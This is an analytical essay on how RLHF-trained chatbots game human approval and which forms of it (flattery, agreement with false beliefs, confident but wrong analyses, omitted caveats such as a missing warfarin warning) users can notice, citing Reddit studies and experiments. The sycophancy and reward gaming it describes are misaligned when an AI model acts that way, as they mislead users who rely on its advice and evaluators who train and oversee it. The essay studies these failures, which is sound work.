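# Which forms of approval gaming large user populations can notice

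## How approval is gamed and how deployment is meant to catch it

Chatbots such as ChatGPT learn part of their behaviour from people's judgements of their answers. Developers turned to this method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), because nobody can write a formula for a good answer to an open question, but almost anyone can read two answers and pick one. A well-known weakness of RLHF is that a model can learn habits that win approval without improving its answers. Most users can recognise gushing praise as one of these habits, but they may need to be experts to spot a subtly wrong analysis. AI companies rely partly on the public to discover such faults after release, so it matters which ones the public can notice.

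### How approval becomes a reward

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the basic form of RLHF in three steps. After its initial training, a language model only continues the text it is given, so developers first turn it into a chatbot by training it on examples of questions with good answers. Next, people compare two or more answers to the same question and choose the one they prefer, and the developers train a second model, the reward model, on those choices. Finally, the chatbot writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more likely. The algorithm usually also penalises the chatbot for changing too much from its starting version, because optimising too hard for the score eventually makes the answers worse.

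The reward model turns choices into numbers. In the usual version, which takes its name from the statisticians Bradley and Terry, the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Two answers with equal scores are equally likely to be chosen, and an answer with a one-point lead is chosen about 73% of the time. Fitting the model means finding the scores that best reproduce the choices people made. The data don't include people's reasons for choosing, so an answer's score goes up whether they chose it because it was right or because it sounded confident.

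Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) distinguish three measures of an answer in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. Developers care about the true measure, such as correctness, but establishing it usually takes careful experts with no time limit. Developers can instead collect the approval of individual evaluators, who are short of time, miss subtle errors and tend to accept answers that are assertive, sycophantic or long. Because asking a person about every answer would cost too much, developers train on an automatic score that imitates those evaluators.

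A chatbot can exploit the gap between the reward model's score and human approval, or the gap between human approval and correctness, and users are much more likely to notice the first. Lambert gives the example of models that repeat rare fragments of text because a quirk in the reward model scores them highly. Any reader would reject such an answer at a glance. But when a wrong answer scores well because people find it convincing, users are likely to miss the error too, since they probably have much the same weaknesses as the people who rated the model.

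Training can also enlarge the evaluators' mistakes. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows how this happens when a user holds a false belief. In its idealised account, training multiplies the starting probability of each answer by e^(β × score), where β is how hard the developers push towards high scores, and then rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose, for illustration, that a chatbot agrees with a user's false belief 20% of the time before this training, and that evaluators choose an agreeing answer over a correcting one only 60% of the time. After training, the chatbot will agree 27% of the time at β = 1 and 65% of the time at β = 5.

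If 60% of evaluators choose the correction instead, the same arithmetic lowers agreement at β = 5 to about 3%. So the evaluators' preferences, not RLHF itself, determine whether training favours telling people they are right. Shapira and colleagues assume unlimited data and perfect training, which no real system has, so their formula is a better guide to the direction of the pressure than to its size. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) concerns a different source of evaluator bias but also assumes that the reward model learns the bias and training then amplifies it.

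Developers now combine RLHF with other methods. Where a computer can check the result, as with a program that must pass tests, they can reward correctness directly. Much advice and most summaries can't be checked this way, and developers also use human approval outside the paid comparisons. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the reward signals for a GPT-4o update that the company withdrew in April 2025 included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. Before a launch, the company also tries a candidate model on a small number of users and looks at how they rate it. An approval signal is any such human judgement that helps to train or select a model. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that judgements from the person who wrote the question make a model more sycophantic than judgements from an independent evaluator, because a person whose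 question contains a misconception will tend to favour an answer that shares it. If they are right, ratings from users are a riskier signal than ratings from hired staff.

### Gaming and honest error

Approval gaming is behaviour that raises the approval an AI system receives without raising the quality that the approval should track. Neither the model nor anyone at the company has to intend it. A reply that pleases people isn't necessarily gaming their approval. Lambert contrasts two replies to someone panicking about a presentation the next day. One is curt, and the other is sympathetic and advises a single practice run and then rest. Most people would probably prefer the sympathetic reply, and it may be the better answer for a frightened person.

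Approval gaming is harder to distinguish from honest error. Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia and adds that she thinks it is Sydney. If the chatbot answers "Sydney", the transcript doesn't show whether it was ignorant and would have told anyone the same, or would have answered "Canberra" if she hadn't mentioned her guess. Shapira and colleagues set aside the ignorant kind of mistake as a "competency failure", which arises even when the user has given no sign of a belief.

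To find out which explanation is true, somebody has to ask the question many times, with and without the guess, using both the current model and the version from before the approval training. If the current model agrees with the false guess more often, approval pressure is making the behaviour more common, which is the test of gaming. If the rate has not changed, the cause lies elsewhere, possibly in the text from which the model first learned. A single transcript seldom establishes a rate, so a user who catches a wrong answer usually cannot tell whether it came from ignorance or gaming. The difference matters to the developer because better knowledge can fix ignorance, whereas fixing gaming requires changing what the training rewards.

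The best-known form of approval gaming is sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. It can be flattery (praising the user or their work) or agreement (endorsing what the user already believes). Shapira and colleagues use the term only for agreement with false beliefs. Other forms don't require pleasing words. Lambert points to preference data that gives too much weight to being supportive or confident and too little to being accurate or suitably unsure. A chatbot can satisfy such evaluators by leaving out its doubts.

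These forms of approval gaming differ in how easily users can notice them. A fault is legible to users if an ordinary user can recognise it from what is on the screen, without having special knowledge or checking anything.

### The argument for learning from release

Iterative deployment means releasing successive models and correcting each one based on what its use reveals. OpenAI explains in *How we think about safety and alignment* that it once expected AI to jump suddenly from toy problems to world-changing ability, so it held back its early model GPT-2 for fear of misuse. It now expects a continuous series of gradually more useful systems. If each system resembles the one before, what a company learns from the current one applies to the next, and deployment "aids rather than opposes safety".

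Scale is a large part of the argument for finding faults through deployment. In an April 2025 interview at the TED conference, transcribed by The Singju Post, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users. He described the way to build safe systems as releasing them and "Getting feedback while the stakes are relatively low". Suppose a fault occurs in one conversation in a million. A test team that reads ten thousand conversations has about a 1% chance of seeing it. If 500 million people each hold one conversation, it will occur about 500 times. Users also ask questions that no test team would have thought of.

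After giving outside developers access to GPT-3 and later models for about two years, OpenAI reported that deployment had taught it far more about safety and misuse than research alone could have, partly because the misuse often differed from what it had feared most. In its 2025 account of the GPT-4o update, the company conceded that "Our evals won't catch everything" (evals are the tests a company runs on a model) and added that real-world use helps it spot subtler problems, such as changes in tone.

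Research from outside the company, done before the chatbots, also supports this. *Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (2021) describes how people detect and investigate harmful behaviour in the systems they use every day, whether or not they know how those systems work, and sometimes find problems that organised audits miss. *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice* (2022) lists search engines, review sites and machine translation among the systems in which users reported problems that expert auditors had missed. Large groups of users therefore seem able to find some kinds of fault better than small teams of experts can. It is less clear whether approval gaming is one of them, because it produces, by definition, answers that people tend to like, which gives users less reason to complain than a biased search result does.

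Advocates of iterative deployment accept that the argument for it has limits. Speaking at Stanford, Altman defended shipping imperfect products with a tight feedback loop, but allowed that future developments could make iterative deployment a worse strategy (STVP transcript, 2024). OpenAI likewise says that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones, and that it may restrict some future systems to trusted users or controlled settings. Both concessions are about models that become more dangerous or are trained differently. A model that is not dangerous can still have faults that its users do not see.

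### From a fault to a public finding

Deployment-based detection means finding a model's faults through its use by the public after release. Two imaginary chatbots show how unevenly it might work.

An assistant might game approval by calling every idea brilliant. If a user describes her plan to sell ice to restaurants by post, the assistant calls it visionary. If she then describes a worse plan, it calls that visionary too. She can see the problem without any expertise, and anyone who doubts her can get the same response by typing in a bad idea of their own.

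A man who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, asks the other chatbot what to do about a sore knee. The reply is friendly, well organised and mostly right. It suggests rest, ice and ibuprofen, but doesn't warn him that taking ibuprofen with warfarin can cause serious bleeding. Perhaps evaluators had found answers with such warnings fussy and marked them down. The man sees nothing wrong because the fault is an omission. If no harm follows, he has no reason to think about the answer again, and he may well give it a thumbs-up.

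For either fault to become public knowledge, several things have to happen:

1. Exposure: somebody meets the behaviour in ordinary use.
2. Noticing: that person recognises it as a fault.
3. Objecting: the person minds. A user can see that praise is overdone and enjoy it all the same.
4. Reporting: the person tells someone, through a rating, a complaint to the company or a public post.
5. Confirmation by others: more people find the same thing, so that it looks like a pattern and not like one bad answer.
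6. Recognition by the developer: the company accepts that the model has the fault.

A company could also learn more directly, without anybody filing a report. Lambert mentions implicit feedback, such as asking for a new answer, closing the tab or writing an angry message. Even then, the user must first have sensed that something was off.

The losses multiply because each step filters what the previous step lets through. Imagine a fault that occurs a million times (the rates that follow are invented too). If 1% of the people who meet it notice, 10% of those object, and 1% of the objectors report it, the company or the public receives ten reports, which may be enough to start a search for others. If only one person in 100,000 notices and the other rates stay the same, ten people notice, one objects, and the expected number of reports is 0.01. A larger public therefore makes up for a fault being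 rare much more easily than for it being hard to notice, and extra users don't help if nobody can notice it.

Coverage is the share of existing approval gaming that a detection method would reveal, and it can be measured by form or by instance. If flattery accounts for 90 of every 100 gamed answers and nine other forms account for the remaining ten, users who notice only flattery cover 90% of the instances but only one form in ten. They would still miss the warfarin answer if it belonged to one of the other nine forms. Researchers can't calculate coverage just by counting the faults that users have exposed, because the total includes faults that nobody has exposed. Estimating that total requires a method that doesn't depend on users noticing, such as an experiment in which the researchers know beforehand which answers are wrong.

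## What a user needs in order to notice

Imagine that Dana, a baker, asks a chatbot to review her plan to supply bread to restaurants. She has $30,000 in savings. Rent and wages will cost her $14,000 a month and ingredients another $6,000. She expects to sell $24,000 of bread a month from the start, with customers paying 60 days after delivery. Her prices are 20% above her costs, so she believes she can offer hesitant restaurants a 20% discount and still break even. Half of her sales will go to one hotel, and she attaches its draft contract.

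The chatbot might game her approval in any of these ways:

- It praises her lavishly, calling the plan visionary and Dana a born entrepreneur, and offers little else.
- It agrees with her mistaken premise and recommends the discount. Bread that costs her $100 to make sells for $120, and 20% off $120 leaves $96, so she would lose $4.
- It gives a confident but wrong cash-flow analysis. A neat table shows her balance rising by $4,000 every month, because it counts each sale as cash on the day of delivery. In fact she will have $10,000 left after one month and be $10,000 short after two.
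- It gives a sound analysis but leaves out the decisive caveat. The chatbot gets the discount and the cash flow right and advises her to borrow $10,000. It doesn't mention that the contract lets the hotel cancel with a week's notice, after which her sales wouldn't even cover rent and wages.

Suppose the chatbot writes replies like these because evaluators approved of them during training. To notice a fault, Dana needs something to make her suspicious. It could be a visible sign in the reply, something she already knows, a comparison, or a later outcome.

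Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, studied how users recognise sycophancy. They searched r/ChatGPT, a Reddit forum with 11.2 million members, for 73 keywords such as "sycophantic", "flattery" and "agreeableness". They found 3,600 posts and 140,416 comments, written by 54,014 people between July and December 2025. They read the material, discarded anything unrelated to sycophancy and sorted the rest into themes. They paraphrased every quotation in the paper to protect the writers.

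### Marks on the surface

Many of the Reddit users noticed stock phrases. They complained of replies that opened with "Beautiful", "Perfect" or "Absolutely phenomenal question", and of exaggerated claims about how clever their ideas were. Some also distrusted the standard closing offer of more help, which they took as an attempt to keep them talking.

A single superlative is weak evidence of approval gaming, since Dana's plan might be excellent. She has more reason to suspect it when the chatbot uses the same word for her plan, a shopping list and an email to her landlord. Someone who uses a chatbot every day will probably notice the pattern sooner than a first-time user.

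This cue concerns tone, which people can notice without doubting the content. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on donation advice in which participants rated AI advisers as both more sycophantic and more trustworthy than human ones. One Reddit user had learned to skip the compliments and go straight to the content. That saves time, but it would not make Dana's wrong cash-flow table any less convincing.

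A developer can also remove the visible sign of the fault without fixing it. Suppose the chatbot calls every plan "commercially sound" in a measured tone. Dana learns no more from that verdict than she did from "visionary", but she has less reason to distrust it.

### What the user already knows

Users can also notice when a chatbot flatters them on subjects they know well. Some of the Reddit users compared its praise with what they knew about the quality of their own writing. One, who relied on ChatGPT for a startup, deliberately gave it weak business logic and problematic ideas, and it supported them all. Dana could do the same by submitting a plan to sell bread for half what it costs her to make. If the chatbot calls that visionary too, she learns that its praise doesn't depend on the plan's quality.

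She can run this test only with a plan she knows is bad. Her years of baking would help her catch a wrong oven temperature, but not a mistake about discounts or payment terms, which are the parts she needs reviewed. Jones, Wong and colleagues note in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) that most messages to ChatGPT ask for information or practical guidance. People often ask for guidance because they lack the knowledge to check it.

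A user can know that chatbots make mistakes without knowing which answers are mistaken. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026) surveyed 960 people in the United States for *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, using scenarios about a fictional chatbot. Participants were widely aware of failures that appear in a chatbot's output, such as invented facts, but often unaware of failures that start with the developer, such as problematic data collection.

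The scenarios, however, spelled the failures out. In one, Waso claims that no African country's name starts with K, with a note that this is wrong because of Kenya. In another, someone cooking for a friend with a nut allergy gets a recipe with a cereal that contains nuts, and the text includes the fact that Waso gives no warning. A real cook would get the recipe without that remark. The survey therefore measures whether people know such failures happen, which is easier than spotting one.

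### Comparison

A user who can't judge an answer may still notice that two answers differ. Some of the Reddit users gave the same prompt to Claude or Gemini and got criticism where ChatGPT had given praise. Others checked a search engine or a book, and one advised consulting at least three independent sources.

A second chatbot's review could expose any of the four faults before Dana spends money. She doesn't need to understand cash flow to see that one table shows her balance rising and another shows her running out of money. If the second chatbot mentions the hotel's right to cancel, she will also learn what the first review left out. The method fails when both chatbots make the same mistake, which could well happen if evaluators with the same weaknesses rated both. Getting a second opinion also takes time, and few people will do it for every answer that looks fine.

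Rewording a question takes less effort. One Reddit user mentioned feeling unwell and having read about reactions, asked whether bananas are an allergen, and got an alarming reply. A neutral question about the benefits and drawbacks of bananas got a more balanced one. This is weak evidence of sycophancy, because the first question included a symptom that a good doctor would also respond to.

A fairer comparison removes only the user's opinion, like asking for Australia's capital without offering a guess. Dana could open a new conversation and ask whether a baker who charges 20% more than her costs makes or loses money when she gives 20% off. If the chatbot now calculates the loss, Dana will see that its first answer was wrong.

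Other users noticed contradictions without setting up a test. One got conflicting answers about dental care, medicine and cars, and concluded that the chatbot was trying to agree rather than to inform. The chatbot told another "You're correct" after every objection, including the mistaken ones. The second observation is better evidence because the chatbot moved toward the user's view each time. Chatbots' answers vary by chance, so a contradiction alone shows that at least one answer is wrong, but not that the chatbot was favoring agreement.

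Comparing versions of a model is harder for ordinary users, who usually have to rely on memory. One Reddit user recalled the April 2025 release of GPT-4o as objective and the versions after May as overly agreeable. Yet OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that April for being sycophantic. The user may have meant the version OpenAI restored, but nobody can tell without saved answers to the same questions.

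Users can also compare their experiences with each other's, provided that somebody has already noticed something and posted about it.

### Later outcomes

Users sometimes learn that an answer was wrong when a program crashes or a cake fails to rise. This can expose gaming only if they still remember the advice when the failure happens and can tell that the advice, rather than something else, caused it.

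Dana has a fairly good chance of discovering that her cash-flow table is wrong. After two months her account is empty, and if she returns to the table she will find that it projected $38,000. Even then, she may blame her customers for paying slowly. The bad discount costs her $4 on each $120 of bread at list price, a loss she could easily overlook among her other expenses. The hotel may go on buying bread for years, giving her no reason to notice the missing caveat. If it does cancel, she will probably be angry with the hotel and not think of the review.

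None of the detection methods that Noshin and colleagues describe involves waiting for an outcome. One user in their study did lose confidence in a project that ChatGPT had encouraged, but this was because other people had realised that the chatbot's eagerness to please was deliberate. People who don't see outcomes can go on trusting a bad adviser. Jones and colleagues found that a chatbot that was always wrong still persuaded participants 48% of the time when they got no feedback.

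### What Reddit posts cannot show

People who noticed nothing don't post about it, so the Reddit study can show which cues were enough for some users to notice, but not how many users missed the same cues or had none at all. Noshin and colleagues acknowledge that Reddit's users are younger, more Western and more tech-savvy than the public. A more representative forum would have the same gap, because users who noticed nothing wouldn't post there either.

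Even a sample this large doesn't show how many users noticed sycophancy. According to Jones and colleagues, more than 700 million people use ChatGPT every week, so the 54,014 people in the study are about one in 13,000 of them. The others may have noticed sycophancy and said nothing, or they may never have noticed it. Not everyone in the sample wrote about sycophancy, since the search terms included broad words such as "conversation", "attitude", "political" and "letter".

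The search also favoured some forms of gaming over others. Its keywords came from research papers on sycophancy, so it was much more likely to find a complaint about flattery than one about a bad cash-flow table. Few errors like the bad table appear in the study, but this doesn't show that they are rare, or even that users fail to notice them.

The researchers relied on users' accounts and did not check the conversations behind them. Some of the accusations may be unfair, because a chatbot that agrees with a user who is right is not gaming anything. The accounts are good evidence that people use these methods, but weaker evidence that the methods give the right answer.

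Some users recognised the behaviour and liked it. Noshin and colleagues matched words against lists of emotional terms and estimated that 9.46% of the discussions expressed serious concern about sycophancy and 9.96% expressed positive feelings about it or related behaviour. Word lists measure attitudes crudely, so the small difference between the figures means little. Users who valued the chatbot's validation, often during illness or loneliness, had no reason to report it as a fault.

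### Why much advice is a credence good

In 1970 the economist Phillip Nelson distinguished search goods, whose quality a buyer can inspect before paying, from experience goods, whose quality becomes clear only in use. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) gives clothes as an example of the first and wine as an example of the second. In *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, Darby and Karni (1973) added credence goods, whose quality remains difficult or expensive to judge even after use.

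The usual example is a mechanic who replaces a car's entire engine when it needs only a small adjustment. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) points out that the owner can see afterwards whether the car runs, but not whether it needed a new engine. *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods* (Chiu and Karni, 2020) describes medical treatment, equipment maintenance and taxi rides in similar terms. The customer can typically judge whether the service was sufficient, but not whether it was necessary.

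Dana is often worse off than the car's owner, because she can't easily tell whether the advice was sufficient either. The car's owner knows the repair failed if the car still won't start. But a bakery can do well despite bad advice or fail despite good advice, and Dana won't see how it would have done with different advice.

Zhang, Li and Bao (2026), in *AI as a Credence Good*, apply the idea to AI services. Users can see the price, the speed and the interface, but often can't tell how reliable the answers are, even after using them. A program may fail only in unusual cases, and wrong legal or medical advice may still persuade a layperson. Users who do discover a mistake may already have acted on it. The paper builds a mathematical model on this premise but doesn't measure how often it holds. The premise matters more as use grows, and *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025) describes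 language models as spreading rapidly through the major credence-goods fields.

Some experimental evidence supports the premise, though it comes from a much simpler kind of adviser. In *Algorithmic advice as a credence good*, Biermann, Horton and Walter report that their 1,263 participants could not verify the quality of an algorithm that helped them with an estimation task. A later account, *Advised by an Algorithm* (2025), describes the task. In each of 16 rounds, participants guessed how many dots were in a picture, saw the algorithm's estimate and could then revise their guess. The algorithm sampled only the edges of the pictures, where there were fewer dots, so its estimates were much too low.

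Telling participants the right number after each round improved their guesses. Explaining how the algorithm worked made them follow it less but didn't improve their guesses. Unlike this algorithm, a chatbot can give reasons, which may help an expert find a mistake but may also make the mistake more convincing to everyone else.

Most replies combine qualities of all three types. Dana can judge the tone of a review as she reads it. She can test a recipe the chatbot suggests by baking the bread and tasting it. But she may never find out whether the review left out a risk.

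The type also depends on the buyer. An accountant could see at a glance that Dana's table treats unpaid invoices as cash. Dulleck and Kerschbamer cite a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to have one of seven major operations than a doctor or a doctor's relative. Doctors' families may differ from other patients in other ways, but the gap is consistent with medical knowledge protecting people from unnecessary surgery. Chiu and Karni describe a field experiment on taxi rides in Athens that leaves less room for other explanations. Drivers took passengers who seemed not to know the best route on significantly longer detours.

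Much of the economics of credence goods is about fraud, in which an expert such as a mechanic recognises a customer's ignorance and profits from it. The comparison with chatbots is limited because a chatbot doesn't need to recognise Dana's ignorance. Training can reward tables that merely look right to evaluators who know no more accounting than she does.

Buyers of credence goods can sometimes make quality easier to check. Dulleck and Kerschbamer open with the old advice to have the mechanic put the replaced part in the trunk, which shows that he did replace it and may show whether it was broken. Cunningham (2025), in *LLM verification*, similarly recommends asking chatbots for an answer together with a way to verify it. He notes that it takes little effort to check whether a sudoku solution is valid or code passes a specific test, but much more to check whether code does everything its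 specification requires.

Dana could ask for a table with the date of every delivery and payment, and would then see that no money arrives for 60 days. This works because she asked about the right thing. A list of checks won't reveal the hotel's right to cancel unless somebody thinks to include the contract.

### When nothing prompts suspicion

If all four cues are missing, a gamed answer looks just like a good one. Suppose Dana gets the sound analysis without the caveat. The tone is sober, the figures agree with everything she knows, she doesn't ask for a second review, and the hotel keeps buying bread. Like the man on warfarin, she has no reason to recheck the answer.

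A large public will include accountants and lawyers who could spot such faults. But they are less likely than Dana to need a chatbot's help with a simple cash-flow table or a short contract, so the people best able to notice these errors may seldom meet them. The cues are therefore spread very unevenly across the four reviews:

| Form of gaming | Fault in Dana's review | Cues available | Who could notice | When |
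|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery | Calls the plan visionary | Stock superlatives; equal praise for a plan she knows is bad | Probably most regular users | While reading, or after a few conversations |
| Agreement with a mistaken premise | Recommends a discount that loses money | Knowledge of markups; a neutral version of the question | Anyone who does the sum, or who asks again without stating a belief | While reading or on asking again; otherwise when she studies her accounts, if at all |
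| Confident but wrong analysis | Counts sales as cash on delivery | Knowledge of accounting; a second analysis; her bank balance | An accountant; Dana herself if she compares analyses or runs out of money | Before she spends anything, if someone checks; otherwise about two months later |
| Missing caveat | Omits the hotel's right to cancel | Knowledge of contracts; a second review that mentions the clause; possibly a cancellation | Someone who reads the contract and sees why the clause matters | Before she signs, if someone checks; otherwise after a cancellation, or never |

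## What users notice of praise and agreement

Reddit complaints cannot show how many users fail to notice sycophancy, but experiments can give a better idea. Several teams have built sycophantic chatbots, given them to some participants and more critical ones to others, and asked both groups for their impressions. The results seem to conflict at first. In one experiment, most participants did not recognise that a chatbot hindering their work was sycophantic. In another, participants easily told sycophantic chatbots from challenging ones.

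### Students who had no warning

In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) asked 24 undergraduates to repair two faulty machine-learning programs, one that predicted people's incomes and one that predicted the quality of wine. The students were novices who knew the basic terms but averaged only about three out of five on an entry quiz. Each program contained four planted errors, such as training data with ten times as many examples of one kind as of the other. Every student repaired one program with a highly sycophantic chatbot and the other with a less sycophantic one, spending 10 to 15 minutes on each. The researchers varied the order and did not tell the students that the chatbots differed.

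Before each chat, the students wrote down what they thought was wrong with the program, and the researchers encouraged them to start from those guesses. A hidden step then picked out any misconceptions in a student's question and passed them to the chatbot. The less sycophantic chatbot had no instructions about how to handle these misconceptions and tended to correct the student, while the other was told to be sycophantic and tended to agree. The researchers wanted to vary how much the chatbots agreed with students without changing how much they flattered them.

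With the less sycophantic chatbot, students achieved on average 49% of the improvement they would have gained by fixing all the planted errors. With the sycophantic one they achieved 5%, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Yet they rated the two chatbots about equally helpful, reliable and enjoyable.

At the end, the researchers asked the 24 students whether they had noticed any differences between the chatbots. Twelve said they had not. Five mentioned other differences, such as the tone, the formatting or the depth of the explanations. Seven described something close to sycophancy, such as agreeableness or a lack of alternative ideas. So 17 of the 24 (71%) did not recognise the sycophancy. In their introduction, Bo and colleagues say that the 71% detected no differences between the chatbots, but five of those students did notice a difference and attributed it to something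 else.

Neither percentage is precise. With so few students, the share of similar novices who would recognise the sycophancy could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to 49%. The sorting also took some judgement. One of the five, listed as having noticed only tone, also said that the less sycophantic chatbot focused more on "the truth and reality".

Some students sensed a difference between the chatbots and blamed themselves. One thought they had done worse with the sycophantic chatbot because they had asked it irrelevant questions. Another thought it had offered no alternatives because nobody had asked it an open question. Both explanations were reasonable given what the students knew, since the two programs had different errors and no student saw both chatbots answer the same question.

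The students did know about sycophancy in general. When the interviewer asked about chatbots in everyday life, twelve of them described ones that contradicted themselves to keep agreeing. One student explained that wrong information is easy to identify in a field you know well but was hard to identify in this task. Neither regular chatbot use nor familiarity with machine learning predicted who noticed, although with 24 people only a strong relationship would have shown up.

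The students' ratings reflected part of the sycophancy's effect, though they didn't identify it as the cause. They gave the less sycophantic chatbot higher marks for suggesting alternative ideas and believed their program had improved more with its help.

### Readers with a checklist

In *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026) wanted a questionnaire for conversations with no right answer, such as those about moral dilemmas or personal troubles. Each participant read one conversation between a user and a chatbot, which the researchers had instructed either to agree and flatter or to challenge the user's view.

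The readers then rated the chatbot from 1 to 5 on a list of statements, which the researchers cut to eight in three groups. The first group, uncritical agreement, includes "Supported A's viewpoint" and, scored in reverse, "Questioned A's assumptions". The second, obsequiousness, includes "Showed excessive flattery" and "Appeared eager to please A". The third is about excitement.

Among 291 readers, the sycophantic chatbots received an average rating of 4.09 and the challenging ones 2.70. This gap is 2.32 standard deviations (d = 2.32), where the standard deviation measures how widely individual ratings spread. Psychologists usually call a d above 0.8 large. If the ratings follow bell curves, a randomly chosen rating of a sycophantic chatbot would exceed a randomly chosen rating of a challenging one about 95% of the time. When 295 other people read a new set of conversations, d fell to 1.57,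 which corresponds to about 87%.

Each reader saw only one conversation, so they did this without a second chatbot for comparison. Language models did even better, with gaps of 4.5 to 5.1 standard deviations when GPT-4, Gemini and Claude models rated 838 conversations on the same eight statements. This kind of sycophancy seems to be easy to find once someone looks for it.

### What a question changes

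Noticing is unprompted when people recognise a fault during ordinary use, and prompted when they recognise it because somebody asked them to look for it. Asking readers to rate "excessive flattery" from 1 to 5 measures prompted noticing, because they must think back over the conversation and search for flattery.

Bo's students fall in between, because the interviewer asked about differences but did not mention sycophancy. Ordinary users get less help than that, since nobody interviews them and they seldom try two contrasting chatbots within an hour and a half. The 29% who recognised the sycophancy may therefore be too high an estimate for novices working alone, although regular users have longer to spot a pattern than the students had.

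The two experiments differ in more than prompting. Rehani's participants read a stranger's conversation, so they had no stake in the user's opinions and received none of the praise. It may be easier to notice a chatbot fawning over somebody else. The two results are also in different units. A gap between average ratings does not show how many readers thought anything was wrong, and someone can agree strongly that a chatbot "supported A's viewpoint" while thinking that A deserved support.

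A longer experiment suggests that people can also notice validation directed at themselves. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Most of them had twelve conversations about their own lives with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, and the rest used no chatbot. At the end, the researchers asked the chatbot users how much their chatbot had validated and challenged them, and the answers matched how each chatbot had been set up. The users had no second chatbot for comparison, but they had three weeks, and their topics required no technical knowledge.

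Prompting is therefore the most likely explanation for much of the gap between the two experiments, but none of these studies isolates its effect. A direct test would give all participants the same sycophantic chatbot, then ask half a pointed question about it and let the other half comment freely.

Prompting also reaches a limit when researchers ask for a judgement instead of a description. In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments on political conversations with chatbots, with 3,285 participants. Hedrih (2026) describes the set-up in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans talked about gun control with an ordinary GPT-4o, a version that affirmed their views or a version that questioned them, while a control group talked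 to a chatbot about cats and dogs. The second experiment covered abortion, immigration and healthcare, and used GPT-5.

The researchers asked participants how biased their chatbot was, so this noticing was prompted too. Participants viewed the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased. Both kinds were biased, one towards the user and the other against, but people noticed only the bias against them. If users complained to a company on that basis, most complaints would be about the disagreeable chatbots.

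### Agreement that passes for fairness

Free comments are better than ratings at showing what people notice unprompted, because participants choose what to mention. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, collected such comments in two experiments about personal conflicts. In one, 804 people imagined that they had written a particular Reddit post. Other Reddit users had judged the post's author to be in the wrong, but the participants did not know this. Each participant read one AI reply that either took the author's side or agreed with the Reddit users.

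In the other experiment, 800 people each had an eight-round conversation with a chatbot about a real conflict from their past. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to treat the person's conduct either as reasonable and justified or as unreasonable and unjustified. The first, sycophantic version endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial models did.

Participants wrote their impressions of the AI before they rated it. Some described the sycophantic version as "objective" or "fair", or as giving an "honest assessment". In an exploratory analysis, Cheng and colleagues found that such remarks were about equally common for both versions, so they did not indicate which version a participant had used.

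This is weaker than showing that nobody noticed the agreement. A man who tells a chatbot about a quarrel with his sister can see that it takes his side. If he already believes he was right, he will naturally conclude that it judged the facts correctly, and he will take its agreement as a sign of quality.

The final version of the work, *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), adds an experiment with 801 people. Half of them believed that the reply came from another person. They trusted it more than those who believed it came from an AI, but a sycophantic reply swayed both groups about equally. It had a stronger effect on participants who believed the adviser was objective, who became surer that they were in the right and less willing to make amends. These participants were probably also the least likely to look for sycophancy, although they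 most needed to notice it.

At least some users seem able to tell an independent adviser from an agreeable one after trying both. Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people talk briefly to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, without labels and in random order, and then choose one to continue with. Those who chose the challenging chatbot were more likely than those who chose the sycophantic one to say that the one they chose gave the most objective advice, though they may have been justifying a choice they had already made.

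### Whether flattery is easier to see than agreement

Rehani's readers, who had a checklist, saw agreement at least as clearly as flattery. In the study with 291 readers, the gap between the chatbots was 2.17 standard deviations for uncritical agreement and 1.85 for obsequiousness. In the repeat, the published averages imply gaps of about 1.4 and 1.3. These figures do not support the simple form of the idea that flattery is easier to notice than agreement. That idea seems plausible and could also explain why the experiments conflict, because Bo's sycophantic chatbot mainly agreed, whereas Rehani's both agreed and flattered.

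These figures don't show whether praise or agreement is easier to notice, because nobody matched the two in strength, and the researchers' chatbots may have agreed more strongly than they flattered. The wording of the statements also differs. Readers rating "excessive flattery" have to judge whether the praise went too far, so a high score means they found fault with it. They can rate "Supported A's viewpoint" just by seeing whose side the chatbot took, and no statement on the scale covers whether A was right.

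Users can easily see that a chatbot agrees with them, but when they are mistaken, they can't tell that it is agreeing with a mistake. Dana, for example, believes that she can give restaurants 20% off and still break even. If the chatbot recommends the discount, she will see that it agrees with her and could report this on a questionnaire. To see the fault, she would have to know that the discount loses money, and if she knew that, she wouldn't have proposed it. She can recognize the flattery in "visionary" without knowing this.

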